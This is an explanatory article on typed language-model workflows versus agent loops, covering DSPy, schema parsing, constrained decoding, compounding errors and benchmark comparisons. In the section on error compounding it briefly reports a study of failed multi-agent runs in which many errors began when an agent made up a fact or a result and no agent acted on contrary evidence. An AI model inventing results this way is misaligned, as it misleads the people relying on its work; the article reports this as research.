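# Typed workflows for language models: predictability, and the problem of discovering workflow structure automatically

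## What is a typed workflow, and how does it differ from an agent loop?

A typed workflow is a computer program that uses a language model for some of its steps and ordinary code for the rest. The programmer fixes the order of the steps and declares what kind of data each one accepts and returns. The program rejects data of the wrong kind. The main alternative is the agent loop, in which the model itself picks the next action, sees the result, and repeats until it decides to stop. Both designs exist because much useful work takes several steps and needs outside help, such as a search or a calculation. They differ in whether code or the model determines the control flow, which is the order in which steps run, including loops, branches and stopping. *LLM-as-Code* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues for moving control flow into code and says that every major agent framework leaves it to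 the model.

### Model calls, tools and the agent loop

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The surrounding software draws one, appends it and repeats. A model call is one such run, from a prompt to a finished reply. Because each draw is random, two calls with the same prompt can return different text. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favors the most likely tokens, but replies still vary somewhat at a temperature of zero. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) attributes this remaining variation to causes such as rounding in floating-point arithmetic and changing server load.

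The same uncertainty applies to instructions about order in a prompt. *Imprompt* (2026), which presents a language for writing prompts as programs, notes that one cannot assume a model generating tokens will carry out a list of commands in sequence.

A tool is a function in ordinary code, such as a search engine or a calculator, that a model can request. The model only writes text that names the tool and its inputs. The surrounding program recognises the request, runs the function and adds the result to the context, which is the text that the next model call receives.

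*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) gave the agent loop its familiar form. At step t the agent has a context c_t = (o_1, a_1, …, o_{t−1}, a_{t−1}, o_t), the observations and actions so far, and draws its next action a_t from a distribution π(a_t | c_t). *ReAct* added thoughts to the set of actions. A thought is free text that changes nothing in the outside world and returns no observation, but it joins the context and so influences what follows. For questions about Wikipedia, the model had three outside actions: "search" returns the first five sentences of a page, "lookup" returns the next sentence containing a given string, and "finish" submits an answer. The model chose among them at every step, so it also decided when to finish.

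When Yao and colleagues labelled a sample of ReAct's failures by hand, 47% were reasoning errors. These included a failure specific to the loop, in which the model gets stuck repeating earlier thoughts and actions. They used PaLM-540B, which is very old by now, but Rabanser and colleagues still used a ReAct-style loop for part of their 2026 tests.

### One maths question, done both ways

*Type-Compliant Adaptation Cascades* (Lin, Peng and colleagues, 2025) explains typed workflows with school mathematics. One question is how much Tom pays in a year if he gets 4 car washes a month at $15 each. A first model call takes the question and returns a rationale, a list of reasoning steps in English. A second model call takes the rationale and returns a formal expression, (15 × 4) × 12. Ordinary code then evaluates the expression and returns the answer, 720.

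Each of these pieces of data has a type, which defines its valid values. A schema is a type written out so that software can check data against it. Lin and colleagues define an Expression as an object with three fields: an operator, which must be one of the four arithmetic signs, and a left and a right side, each either a whole number or another Expression. Tom's expression is a multiplication with 12 on the right and a smaller Expression, 15 × 4, on the left. Because the definition refers to itself, it covers expressions nested to any depth.

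A model returns only a string, so the program needs a parser, a function that takes the string and the declared type and returns either an object of that type or an error. The reply "Tom pays $720 a year" is true, but it yields an error because it lacks the required operator and two sides. After an error, Lin and colleagues' procedure samples another reply, up to a fixed number of attempts. A companion function turns each object back into one standard string, so that the next model call always receives its input in the same format. To specify which type the model should produce, a software library writes the type's definition into the prompt as a few lines of Python, with a small worked example. *Probabilistic Programs of Thought* (2026) likewise describes code generation as sampling tokens, parsing them as a program and executing it.

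Constrained decoding is a stricter technique that blocks tokens during generation if they would break a required format. Type compliance is the probability that a model's output parses as the declared type.

Parsing checks only the form of the output. Had the second call returned 15 × 12, the string would have parsed and the code would have computed 180, the cost of one wash a month. An expression can also parse and give the right answer even though the model did part of the arithmetic itself. In a published output of Lin and colleagues' system, the question asks for Joseph's total spending when he spends $500 in May and $60 less in June. The model wrote 500 + 440, having already done the subtraction, so the code did only the addition.

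Suppose an agent loop with a calculator as its tool gets Tom's question. In one run, the model might request 15 × 4 to get the monthly cost, read 60, then request 60 × 12 and finish with 720. In another, it might send the whole product to the calculator at once, or work out the answer in its thoughts without using the calculator. It might also stop at 60. The program allows all of these runs because no step requires the model to produce an expression. This freedom can help when the question is missing information. If it left out the price of a car wash, an agent with a search tool could look for it, whereas the three-step workflow has no step for that and could at best fail.

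Anthropic's developer guide *Building effective agents* makes much the same distinction between workflows, which run through "predefined code paths", and agents, which direct their own process. A workflow can also contain loops. For example, a program that retries a failed search once is still a workflow, because a programmer wrote the retry and its limit.

### Declarative programs and DSPy

Lin and colleagues call their way of defining workflows declarative, meaning that the designer states what each step takes in, what it returns and what it is for, but not how the step does it. For the second step of the maths workflow, the designer states that a rationale goes in and an Expression comes out. The designer doesn't fix the prompt's wording, the examples in it or the model's weights, so the workflow can later be trained on data.

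*DSPy* (Khattab, Singhvi and colleagues, 2023) brought this style to language models. At the time, developers mostly built multi-step systems from long prompt strings, which they tuned by hand through trial and error. DSPy replaces the string with a signature, such as "question -> answer", which is enough to define a step. It infers the task from the field names, so "english_document -> french_translation" produces a request for a translation. A module then supplies the method. Predict prompts the model for the output directly, while ChainOfThought prompts it for reasoning first. Either works with any signature, so a developer can switch methods by changing one word of the program. Switching from Predict to ChainOfThought raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 24% to 50% on 300 development questions from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school maths problems, before any prompt tuning.

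Control flow in DSPy is ordinary Python. For questions that need facts from several articles, Khattab and colleagues wrote a program that runs a loop exactly twice, each time composing a search query and fetching passages, and then answers. They also offer ReAct, an agent loop, as a ready-made module, and limit it to five rounds in their example. An agent loop can therefore be a single step in a workflow, and many real systems combine the two this way.

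Declarative and typed are separate properties, though they often occur together. In 2023 the fields of a DSPy signature held free text by default, and Khattab and colleagues were still exploring types such as whole numbers. By 2025 Lin and colleagues could use their Expression type directly in a DSPy signature when they compared their own system with DSPy. A more recent declarative language, *PPDL* (2026), handles GSM8K in three steps. A model solves the problem, Python code extracts the number that follows an agreed marker, and a model acting as judge scores the solution. A reply that causes an error gets a large negative score, which in effect filters it out.

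### Template, realized graph and trace

People often draw a workflow as a graph. Each node is a single step, such as a model call, a search or a check, and the edges show which steps depend on others. The workflow's structure consists of its steps, their dependencies and the data that passes between them. *From Static Templates to Dynamic Runtime Graphs* (Yue, Bhandari and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for improving workflows, distinguishes three objects that people tend to confuse when they talk about "the workflow".

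The template is the reusable design, which exists before any question arrives. It includes the nodes and edges, each node's settings (such as its prompt and model), the rule that determines which node runs next, and any changes the system may make to itself. The realized graph is the structure used in one run. For Tom's question, it is the whole chain of three steps. If the template had a branch that sent trivial sums straight to the expression step, the realized graph for such a sum would lack the rationale step. The trace is the sequence of states, actions, observations and costs in a run. It might show that the first attempt at an expression failed to parse, that the second succeeded, and how many tokens each used. Two runs with the same template and realized graph can have different traces.

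Agent loops fit this scheme a little awkwardly. One can draw a ReAct agent as a fixed graph with a model node, a tool node and an arrow back to the model. The graph is accurate but gives little information, because one usually wants to know the order of the tool calls, and that appears only in the trace.

Yue and colleagues sort the literature chiefly by when the structure is settled, and then by how much of it can vary at run time. Their categories look like this when applied to the maths workflow:

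| When the structure is settled | What can vary at run time | How a maths system might work |
|---|---|---|
| Before deployment | Nothing | Every question goes through rationale, expression and evaluation |
| Before each run | Which parts of a larger fixed graph are active | A difficulty estimate switches the rationale step on or off |
| Before each run | The whole graph | A model writes a new workflow for this question, and the system then runs it |
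| During the run | Steps and connections, in response to results | After a failed check, the system adds a second solver |

Yue and colleagues call the first row static and the other three dynamic. Under these rules, a workflow with a branch that the programmer wrote in advance is still static, however often the branch runs. A system whose model writes a new workflow for each question is dynamic, even if the model learned to do this months ago, because the graph for a question doesn't exist until the question arrives. A workflow is also called task-level if it serves a whole family of tasks, or query-level if it serves a single request. Lin and colleagues' workflows are static, task-level and hand-designed. Getting software to discover such a structure is a separate and harder problem.

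### Four meanings of "predictable"

Anthropic recommends workflows for well-defined tasks because they "offer predictability and consistency", and agents for open-ended problems where nobody can foresee the number of steps. Its guide draws on work with dozens of teams but gives no measurements. It also doesn't specify what is predictable, which can mean at least four things here: the form of the output (whether it has the declared type), the path (whether the same steps run in the same order), resource use (tokens, time and money), and the correctness of the result.

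Rabanser and colleagues offer measures for three of these, all based on running the same task several times. For the path, they compare how often each kind of action occurs across runs, and separately how far the order of actions differs. For cost, they divide the standard deviation of each resource by its mean. For results, they compute

C_out = (1/T) Σ_t (2p_t − 1)²

where T is the number of tasks and p_t is the share of runs that succeed on task t. Five successes in five runs score 1, four in five score 0.36, and an even split scores 0. Five failures in five also score 1. A system that is reliably wrong gets full marks, so this number means little unless accuracy stands beside it. The form of the output has no separate place among these consistency measures; type compliance is the natural measure for it. (Rabanser and colleagues use the word "predictability" itself for something else again,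 namely whether an agent's stated confidence matches its rate of success.)

They tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on general assistant tasks and simulated customer service, with five runs per task and the temperature at zero wherever the model allowed it. Consistency of results was low for all of them. The agents tended to choose similar kinds of action from run to run but in varying order, and their token and compute use varied widely, especially on the more open-ended assistant tasks. This is good evidence that agents which choose their own steps are unpredictable in path, resource use and correctness, but the study did not include typed workflows, so it can't show whether they do better.

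A system can also be predictable in one of the four senses but not in another. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions and measures, suggests that an agent with a consistent path will probably have consistent costs. This is plausible, though a long rationale or a few failed parses will raise the cost even on a fixed path. Correctness is the sense least tied to the other three. An agent can reach the right answer to the problem about Tom's car washes, 720, by a different route every time. A typed workflow that writes 15 × 12 for the same problem returns the wrong answer, 180, even though it follows its usual path at its usual cost and passes the type check.

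## Why would moving control flow into code make a system more predictable?

A program carries out a loop exactly as written, but a model asked to follow the same loop may not. Qi and colleagues build their case on this difference, dividing the steps of a workflow into two kinds. Looping, branching and stopping are correct only if the system does exactly what the designer specified. Summarising a page or judging a patch has no single correct output, and a model is useful for these steps because it can handle unfamiliar input.

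Qi and colleagues give the example of a task that fetches eight web pages, summarises each and writes a report. In code, a three-line loop visits every page once. In an agent loop, the model decides after each result whether to fetch another page, write a summary or start the report. Because the model samples each decision, it may fetch the first page twice, skip the fifth or stop early. A good model will rarely do this with eight pages. Qi and colleagues argue that a better model or prompt makes such errors rarer, but only writing the loop in code guarantees eight passes.

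Coded control flow guarantees the path and, to a large extent, resource use, but not the quality of the summaries. It also repeats a programmer's mistakes, so if the list leaves out a page, every run leaves it out. A coded workflow can still leave some control with the model. Qi and colleagues allow a program to prompt the model to choose the next stage and to branch on the answer. The program limits the options, but the model's choice is still sampled, so it can vary between runs.

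### How errors compound

Suppose a task needs 20 control decisions, such as what to do next and when to stop, and 10 judgement steps, such as summaries. If a model handles all 30 and gets each right 99% of the time, the chance of an error-free run is 0.99^30, or 74%. If code handles the control decisions, only the judgement steps can go wrong, and the chance rises to 0.99^10, or 90%. If the model is right 99.9% of the time, moving the control decisions into code raises the chance from 97% to 99%.

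As the model improves, the advantage of code shrinks from about 16 percentage points to 2, but the agent loop still fails roughly three times as often because it has three times as many chances to fail. People also give better models longer tasks. With ten times as many steps of each kind, the 99.9% model's success rate falls back to 74% with the agent loop and 90% with code.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) solve the same formula for task length in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. If a model completes each step correctly with probability p, it can finish a task of about ln(s)/ln(p) steps with probability s. For a 50% chance of success, that is 69 steps when p = 0.99 and 693 when p = 0.999. They use the result to argue for better models, since a small gain in accuracy per step makes much longer tasks possible.

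The formula assumes that each step is equally likely to succeed whatever happened before, and that any error ruins the run. Sinha and colleagues tested the first assumption by asking models to keep a running total of numbers from a dictionary. They told the models which entries to look up at every turn, so the models had nothing to plan. Accuracy per turn fell as the run went on, and it fell further when the researchers planted wrong totals in the history. Earlier errors therefore made later ones more likely, even in models with more than 200 billion parameters. The Qwen3 models that reasoned at length before answering did not show this effect, so treating steps as independent may be a fair approximation for many current models.

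The second assumption is further from the truth, because agents often notice and repair their mistakes. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) marked the errors in runs of agents that operate websites and desktop software. On tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer jobs, the agents repaired 54.8% of 1,202 errors without help, usually within a few steps. The share was 45.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 65.9% for the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5. Agents also sometimes completed tasks despite unrepaired errors. Across all runs that contained errors, they completed the task in 60.0% of those where they repaired every error and 20.6% of those where they repaired none.

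If an agent repairs a share r of its errors, its accuracy per step rises from p to 1 − (1 − p)(1 − r). Putting Duan and colleagues' repair rates into the 30-step example gives a rough idea of how much this matters:

| Assumption | Model handles all 30 steps | Code handles 20, model handles 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 99% right, no repair | 74% | 90% |
| 99.9% right, no repair | 97% | 99% |
| 99% right, both designs repair 54.8% of errors | 87% | 96% |
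| 99% right, only the agent loop repairs, at 65.9% | 90% | 90% |

An agent that repairs two thirds of its mistakes does as well as a workflow that has a third as many chances to err but cannot correct its mistakes. Repairs take extra steps, so the agent's path and cost vary even when its answers are equally good.

Agents can't be relied on to notice their errors, however. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen et al., 2026) examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. The sample contains only failures, and a language model annotated them, so these figures can't show how often agents repair errors in general. But they suggest a use for code, which can force a check at a set point whether or not the model has flagged a problem. A fixed order of steps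 would not be enough by itself, since many of the errors began when an agent made up a fact or a result.

### Rules in a prompt and rules in code

Designers usually put an agent's procedure in the prompt. Qi and colleagues print an example for adding a feature to a Python codebase, whose rules include running the linter (a program that checks code for common faults) before any commit and changing at most three files per commit. Citing earlier studies rather than their own measurements, they report that models follow fewer of the rules as the list grows, and stop following the procedural ones first because these depend on keeping track of how far the task has got. In a coded workflow, the program runs the linter and then commits, so the order doesn't depend on the model following an instruction.

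*Blueprint First, Model Second* (Qiu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built at Alibaba on this principle. Experts write their procedure as a program, called a blueprint, and an engine executes it. The program calls a model only for limited jobs, such as interpreting a log, and can check the format of the reply before using it.

One blueprint diagnoses Java servers that run out of memory. It needs a heap dump, which is a copy of everything in the server's memory. Taking one briefly freezes the server, and users notice if it is still handling traffic. The engine therefore halts unless the server is already out of the pool that receives traffic. Before this check existed, about six dumps a quarter were taken on live servers, and afterwards none were. These are internal figures, and Qiu and colleagues do not say how many of the six were taken by agents and how many by engineers. Even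 so, nothing the model writes can trigger a dump without passing the check.

They also tested the design on TravelPlanner, a benchmark in which a system plans trips under many constraints. Their system produced a fully valid plan for 35.56% of requests, compared with 18.00% for the multi-agent planner ATLAS and 10.40% for a ReAct loop, all with Claude Sonnet 4. It took 10.2 steps on average, against 14.0 for ReAct. The gain came from commonsense rules that the blueprint enforces in code, such as never visiting the same restaurant twice. Its plans satisfied all of these rules 54.44% of the time, against 31.00% for ATLAS. The blueprint enforced user-stated requirements, such as a budget, less, and it did slightly worse than ATLAS on them, with 38.89% against 42.00%.

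Qiu and colleagues tested whether the blueprint did better only because it contained more knowledge about travel. They copied its rules into the other systems' prompts and ran 100 tasks. Their system scored 37.2, ATLAS 24.5 and ReAct 17.0, so the same rules worked better as code than as instructions.

The direction of this result is more believable than its size because the published numbers are inconsistent. Qiu and colleagues count only 11 violations of commonsense rules in 1,000 plans, but their pass rate implies that about 456 of those plans broke at least one rule. They also define the score in the 100-task test as the average of two pass rates. Their system's main results would give an average of about 71, but the reported score is 37.

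### How much the model has to read

In an agent loop, each step's output becomes part of every later prompt. If a step adds 2,000 tokens, the fiftieth prompt is about 100,000 tokens long, and the model processes about 2.5 million over the whole run. Once the history outgrows the model's limit, the software must cut or summarise it, and may lose important information. Qi and colleagues add that models reason less well over long prompts even below the limit.

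In Qi and colleagues' design, context follows the nesting of function calls. Suppose function A calls function B, and B calls the model for step C. The context for that call contains A, B and C in full. When C finishes, B keeps a one-line summary of it. The context for the next model call, D, contains A, B and the summary, but none of C's working. Qi and colleagues conclude that context length depends on call depth, the number of functions nested inside one another, and not on the number of steps.

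That claim is a little too strong, because a function that loops over many items collects a summary of each, as in their own example of a code reviewer that keeps one per file. Still, a list with one line per file grows far more slowly than a full transcript. Shorter contexts may also improve correctness. Sinha and colleagues found that removing earlier turns made models without extended reasoning less likely to repeat their errors. However, a summary can omit a detail that a later step needs.

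### Testing the claim

Qi and colleagues support their argument with an agent for OSWorld. Running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, it completed 86.8% of its tasks within 15 steps. The benchmark's public leaderboard lists the same model at 72.1% with up to 100 steps.

These two numbers probably do not cover the same tasks. The agent targets three of OSWorld's domains, and no single weighting of the three domain scores produces both 86.8 and 72.1. It is safer to compare the domains one at a time:

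| Domain | Coded loop, up to 15 steps | Same model on the leaderboard, up to 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 93.5% | 78.5% |
| Several applications | 80.0% | 60.2% |
| Operating system | 100.0% | 91.7% |

The coded agent leads in all three. But Qi and colleagues took the baseline from the leaderboard instead of running it themselves, and their agent may have better prompts, tools or built-in knowledge of the tasks. A step may not mean the same amount of work in both systems, since a coded function can wrap several model calls. They did not test a version of their agent with the same parts but with control flow left to the model. The result shows that a coded loop can do very well on these tasks, but not how much of the lead comes from control flow.

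Lwin and Kumar (2026), in *Deterministic vs. LLM-Controlled Orchestration for COBOL-to-Python Modernization*, did isolate control flow, on a different task. Three models translated programs from COBOL, an old business language, into Python. The prompts, tools and source programs stayed the same. The only difference was whether code or the model decided which tools to use, in what order, when to retry and when to stop.

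On this task, moving control into code made the execution path fixed and cut token use by a factor of up to 3.5, but did little for correctness. Average accuracy was almost identical, for example 96.6% with code in control and 96.4% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in control. Bad runs were slightly better with code in control, with accuracy at the fifth percentile 0.3 to 1.0 points higher. Model control more often produced a program that passed every test, by 1.6 to 3.4 points. These results fit the idea that a model free to retry can make up for its extra chances to err, but uses many more tokens doing so.

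### A million moves without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) took fixed control to an extreme with the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 2^20 − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. A program ran the loop and made separate calls to a small model, gpt-4.1-mini, for every move. Each call received the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and returned the next move and the resulting position.

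At a million moves, even a model that is right 99.9% of the time would make about a thousand mistakes. The program therefore held a vote on each move, drawing replies until one answer was ahead of every other by k votes, with k = 3. If the right answer has probability p and competes with a single wrong one, the vote picks the right answer with probability

p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

For p = 0.999 and k = 3, the vote picks the wrong move about once in a billion moves, so the whole run has about a 99.9% chance of succeeding. The actual run had no errors. The program also discarded replies that were too long or in the wrong format, and drew new ones instead of repairing them. Meyerson and colleagues had found that a badly formatted reply was often a sign of confused reasoning, so the strict parser helped catch reasoning errors as well as formatting errors.

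The researchers supplied both the strategy and the division into single moves, and a few lines of ordinary code can solve the puzzle without a model. They therefore demonstrated reliable execution of a known procedure. They leave open whether there are important problems that nobody can break into such small steps, or for which finding the steps would take too much computation.

Voting also depends on the model's errors being scattered. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) applied the same method to Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two rows of n pieces swap places in (n + 1)² − 1 moves. In a few positions, the model o4-mini was consistently wrong more than half the time. Voting makes the result worse in such positions. With p = 0.4 and k = 3, by the formula, voting gives the right answer only 23% of the time. When each call played one isolated move, o4-mini could not reliably get past n = 11,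 which takes 143 moves.

A very short context protects a model from its past errors, but it can also remove the information needed to correct them. Each isolated call received only the current position, so the model could not tell that an earlier move was wrong and had no chance to repair it. To address this, Pushkin and Abbé had the model plan eight moves ahead whenever its answers disagreed, and combined the votes of overlapping plans. This extended o4-mini's reach to n = 13, or 195 moves.

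### Declaring the pipeline separately

In the systems described so far, control flow is part of a program. *A Declarative Language for Building And Orchestrating LLM-Powered Agent Workflows* (Daunis, 2025) describes a system at PayPal that stores it as data instead. PayPal's language declares the whole pipeline, including its branches and loops, whereas a DSPy signature declares what a single step should do. A compiler checks the declaration for faults such as undefined variables and converts it to JSON, a common text format for structured data. Engines written in Java, Python or Go can then run the same JSON file.

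*SPL* (2026) presents another language of this kind and compares the idea to SQL, in which people state what data they want from a database but not how to retrieve it. That separation let engineers keep improving the retrieval methods without changing the language.

The main benefit for predictability is control over changes. A team can see which step differs between two versions of a pipeline, try both on live traffic, and go back to the old version without redeploying the software.

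Daunis compared the system with conventional code on 1,000 customer sessions, using the same model and tools. The success rate rose from 78% to 89%, the average number of steps fell from 9.2 to 6.4, and the code shrank from 850 lines to 220. Daunis works at PayPal, so PayPal was testing its own product, and only in one business. The baseline was a program that chained functions together, not an agent loop, so the test provides little evidence about taking control away from a model. PayPal's language even includes a step in which the model picks its own tools.

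### Tasks with no known structure

All of these designs need someone who knows the right steps. Qi and colleagues claim only that structure people already know should go into code, and they accept that fully exploratory work, such as brainstorming or research without clear stages, may suit an agent loop better. Qiu and colleagues found the same limit on ScienceWorld, a simulation of school science experiments. Both their blueprint and a ReAct agent failed on tasks about plant growth and genetics, which required discoveries that could not be planned for in a fixed procedure.

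Writing down a known procedure need not take long. Three of Qiu and colleagues' blueprints are between 87 and 332 lines long. People at Alibaba wrote 53 workflows with the help of coding agents, and more than 90% of the workflows passed their checks within five rounds of dialogue. Some of the others stalled because the business rules contradicted each other, and the people responsible had to settle the conflict before anyone could write the program.

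Even for an open-ended job such as searching a codebase for security problems, Qi and colleagues suggest a loop in which the program sets the maximum number of steps and the tests for stopping, while the model chooses each step. The path remains unpredictable, but the model can't change the limit on the number of steps.

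## What can types and static checks guarantee, and what can they not?

Code can set the order of the steps, but a model still writes much of the data that passes between them. A workflow can make that data fit a declared type by parsing each reply and asking again after an error, by blocking invalid tokens while the model writes, or by testing the finished object. Other checks need only the workflow's design, so they can run before any model call. These methods can guarantee the form of the data and limit the length of a run, but an answer can pass all of them and still be wrong.

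### Parsing and retrying

The number of calls needed when a workflow parses outputs and retries failures depends on the type compliance rate, c. If attempts are independent, the workflow needs 1/c calls on average, and k attempts in a row all fail with probability (1 − c)^k. Three attempts all fail 0.1% of the time when c = 0.9 and 66% of the time when c = 0.13.

Both values are realistic for a small model. *JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) collected 9,558 real schemas written in JSON Schema, the standard language for describing JSON data. Llama-3.2-1B, writing freely after two examples, produced valid output for 90% of the schemas for function calls, but for only 13% of those with 100 to 500 fields. These are percentages of schemas, not of repeated attempts at the same schema, so the model might fail on some schemas however many times the program retries. More recent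 small models do better. *STAGE* (2026) reports that 92.1% of Qwen3-4B's outputs were valid on a different set of schemas.

Retrying also requires some variation between attempts. At a temperature of zero, a second call will usually repeat the mistake unless the program changes the prompt, for example by adding the error message. A strict parser also rejects correct answers that don't match the expected format.

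### Blocking tokens

Constrained decoding starts from a grammar, a set of rules that define the valid strings, which software compiles from the type. At each position it sets the probability of every forbidden token to zero and scales up the rest:

P_C(s_t) = P(s_t) · 1[s_t is allowed] / Z_t

Here P(s_t) is the model's own probability for the token s_t given the text so far, and Z_t is the total probability of the allowed tokens. *Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula to prove that blocking tokens never makes the right answer less likely. If P(Y*) is the unconstrained model's probability of writing the right answer Y*, the constrained model's probability is P(Y*) / (Z_1 · Z_2 · … · Z_T), which is at least as high because no Z_t is greater than 1. The proof assumes that the prompt and the reasoning before the answer are the same in both cases, and that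 the grammar allows the right answer.

The comparison is with a single free attempt, and blocking can do worse than retrying. Suppose a field about a refund accepts only "approve" or "reject". The model starts with "approve" 90% of the time, but nine in ten of those replies add a condition, such as "once the customer sends a receipt", which the field does not allow. It starts with "reject" the other 10% of the time, and nine in ten of those replies are valid.

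| Method | Returns "approve" | Returns "reject" | Returns nothing valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| One free attempt | 9% | 9% | 82% |
| Retry until valid | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Block forbidden tokens | 90% | 10% | 0% |

Blocking raises the probability of both answers, as the proof requires, but it turns conditional approvals into unconditional ones. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) describes the cause: the decoder checks whether the next token breaks the grammar but does not account for how likely the model is to finish validly from there. Retrying keeps valid replies in the same proportions as in the model's own distribution, but here it takes between five and six calls on average.

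Blocking illegal tokens doesn't guarantee a finished object either. A decoder can legally keep opening nested lists until it reaches its token limit. *Stay Within Your Bounds* (2026) reports that raising the limit from 512 to 4,096 tokens barely helped, and that the share of outputs satisfying the schema stayed well below 100% for every existing method tested.

How constraints affect generation speed depends on the engine, the software that compiles the schema and computes the allowed tokens. In Geng and colleagues' main speed test, an 8-billion-parameter model took 15 to 17 milliseconds per token without constraints. With Outlines, it took 30 to 47 milliseconds per token, after 3 to 8 seconds compiling the schema. With Guidance, it took 6 to 10 milliseconds per token, because Guidance fills in some tokens, such as field names, without running the model.

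### How much of real schemas the engines cover

JSON Schema has many features, and no engine in Geng and colleagues' study supported all of them. They distinguish declared coverage (the engine accepts the schema without an error), empirical coverage (the output in a test was valid) and true coverage (the engine allows exactly the valid outputs). Nobody can measure true coverage by sampling, because most schemas allow infinitely many outputs. Empirical coverage in January 2025 looked like this:

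| Schemas | No engine | Guidance | XGrammar | Outlines | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function calls | 90% | 96% | 93% | 95% | 89% |
| GitHub, 10–30 fields | 65% | 86% | 79% | 59% | 29% |
| GitHub, 30–100 fields | 38% | 69% | 52% | 29% | 12% |
| GitHub, 100–500 fields | 13% | 41% | 28% | 3% | 9% |

Outlines did worse than no engine on the larger schemas mainly because it often ran past the 40-second limit. OpenAI's service rejected most of the GitHub schemas, but in each row its output was valid for at least 92% of the schemas it accepted. This comparison is rough because the service ran OpenAI's own model, while the other columns show results for Llama-3.2-1B. For a typed workflow, rejecting a schema is the better way to fail because the programmer finds out at once.

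An engine can also accept a schema and silently ignore part of it. Of the 45 categories in the official JSON Schema test suite, XGrammar had compile errors in 3 but let invalid data through in 38. Guidance had compile errors in 25 and let invalid data through in 1. In 2026 *STAGE* found that XGrammar compiled 798 of 851 schemas, but that count doesn't show how many it fully enforced. A workflow that uses constrained decoding should therefore still parse the result.

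A constraint can also be too strict and forbid valid output. *DConstrain* (Cao, Ma et al., 2026) studies diffusion language models, which fill in many positions of a text at once. Earlier exact decoders for these models forced the fields of an object into a fixed order, because a finite-state machine needs at least 2^k states to allow k required fields in any order. When any order was allowed, DiffusionGemma's accuracy on a function-calling benchmark rose from 37.27% to 81.56%.

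### Whether a required format harms reasoning

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam et al., 2024) reported that models reasoned less accurately when they had to write in a structured format. Later studies separate two possible causes: the prompt's instructions to use the format and the decoder that enforces it.

Lee and colleagues found that most of the accuracy loss in open-weight models came from asking for a format in the prompt, rather than from enforcing it. Across six such models and tests in maths, science and logic, asking for a format lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points on average, and enforcing it lowered accuracy by another 1.6. Three recent commercial models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, lost almost no accuracy when the prompt asked for a format, and often gained some. Nguyen and colleagues gave both methods the same prompt and format, and found that constrained decoding matched or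 beat unconstrained generation in models of up to 27 billion parameters.

Nguyen and colleagues count an answer as wrong if a program cannot extract it, even when the content is right, while Lee and colleagues try to recover answers from badly formatted replies. The stricter scoring fits a workflow without retries, because the next step can't use a reply that doesn't parse.

Other results fit less well. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that enforcing JSON lowered accuracy by 25.3 points for Llama-3.1-8B and 1.2 points for Qwen3-8B. Asking for JSON without enforcing it changed accuracy by between −5.7 and +3.4 points. Geng and colleagues had found that constraints raised Llama-3.1-8B's score on grade-school maths by 1.5 to 3.7 points, using a format with a field for reasoning before the answer. Because the results for this one model differ so much, the effect must depend heavily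 on the task, the prompt and the schema.

*Capacity, Not Format* (2026) proposes that a format reduces accuracy when the task already takes the model close to its limit. On one task, Sonnet 4.6 scored about 89% whatever the format, while the weaker Haiku lost 36 points. On hard competition problems, even Opus 4.7 fell from 96.2% to 91.0% with JSON. This would explain why small models lose more accuracy, but not the disagreement about Llama.

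Papers also disagree about whether enforcing a schema helps models fill in JSON correctly. *STAGE* found that it raised Qwen3-4B's share of valid outputs from 92.1% to 95.2%, but lowered the share that matched the reference exactly from 38.4% to 34.3%. *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026) instead reports that enforcing a schema's grammar increased exact matches on a benchmark of 100 tasks.

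The most dependable remedy is to let the model reason before it formats its answer. Lee and colleagues recovered most of the lost accuracy by having the model answer freely and then reformat the answer in a second call, or by turning on extended thinking. According to Nguyen and colleagues, the second call nearly doubles token use, whereas switching from free text to constrained output within one call adds fewer than 15 tokens. Lin and colleagues' maths workflow already uses separate calls for the rationale and the Expression. Training can also teach a model to comply with a type, which leaves less for the decoder to enforce.

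### Testing the finished object

A predicate is a function that returns true or false. Validation checks a parsed object, using anything else the program can look up, and either passes it on or reports a failure. A predicate can express rules that are awkward or impossible to write as a grammar, such as that the lines of an invoice add up to its total, or that a customer number exists in the database. A predicate written as ordinary code usually takes almost no compute to run. A test such as "this summary is faithful to the article" needs another model call, and each rejection may mean a retry.

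The decoder can enforce simple predicates while the model generates its answer. Nguyen and colleagues restricted answers on a maths competition to whole numbers from 0 to 999, because the competition allows no others. On a puzzle that asks for the last letters of four names, they allowed only four-letter answers. Rules like these improved accuracy by up to 17.4%, and did so more consistently than enforcing the format alone.

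A mistaken rule does more harm when it constrains the decoder than when it is checked after parsing. If a programmer forbids negative numbers and the right answer is a loss of $300, the constrained model has to write a wrong answer, and the workflow continues with it. A check after parsing would reject the right answer repeatedly, and somebody would probably notice.

### A lambda calculus for agents

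The methods above check single outputs, while Liu (2026), in *λ_A*, tries to prove properties of whole agents. Liu extends the lambda calculus, a minimal language in which every program consists of functions, with constructs for agents. The construct "lam" calls a model with a fixed prompt, "tool" calls an outside function, "case" chooses a branch by its label, "guard" applies a predicate, and "mem" adds a memory. The loop fix_n repeats its body at most n times, so a ReAct agent limited to 20 steps becomes fix_20 around a body that performs one step.

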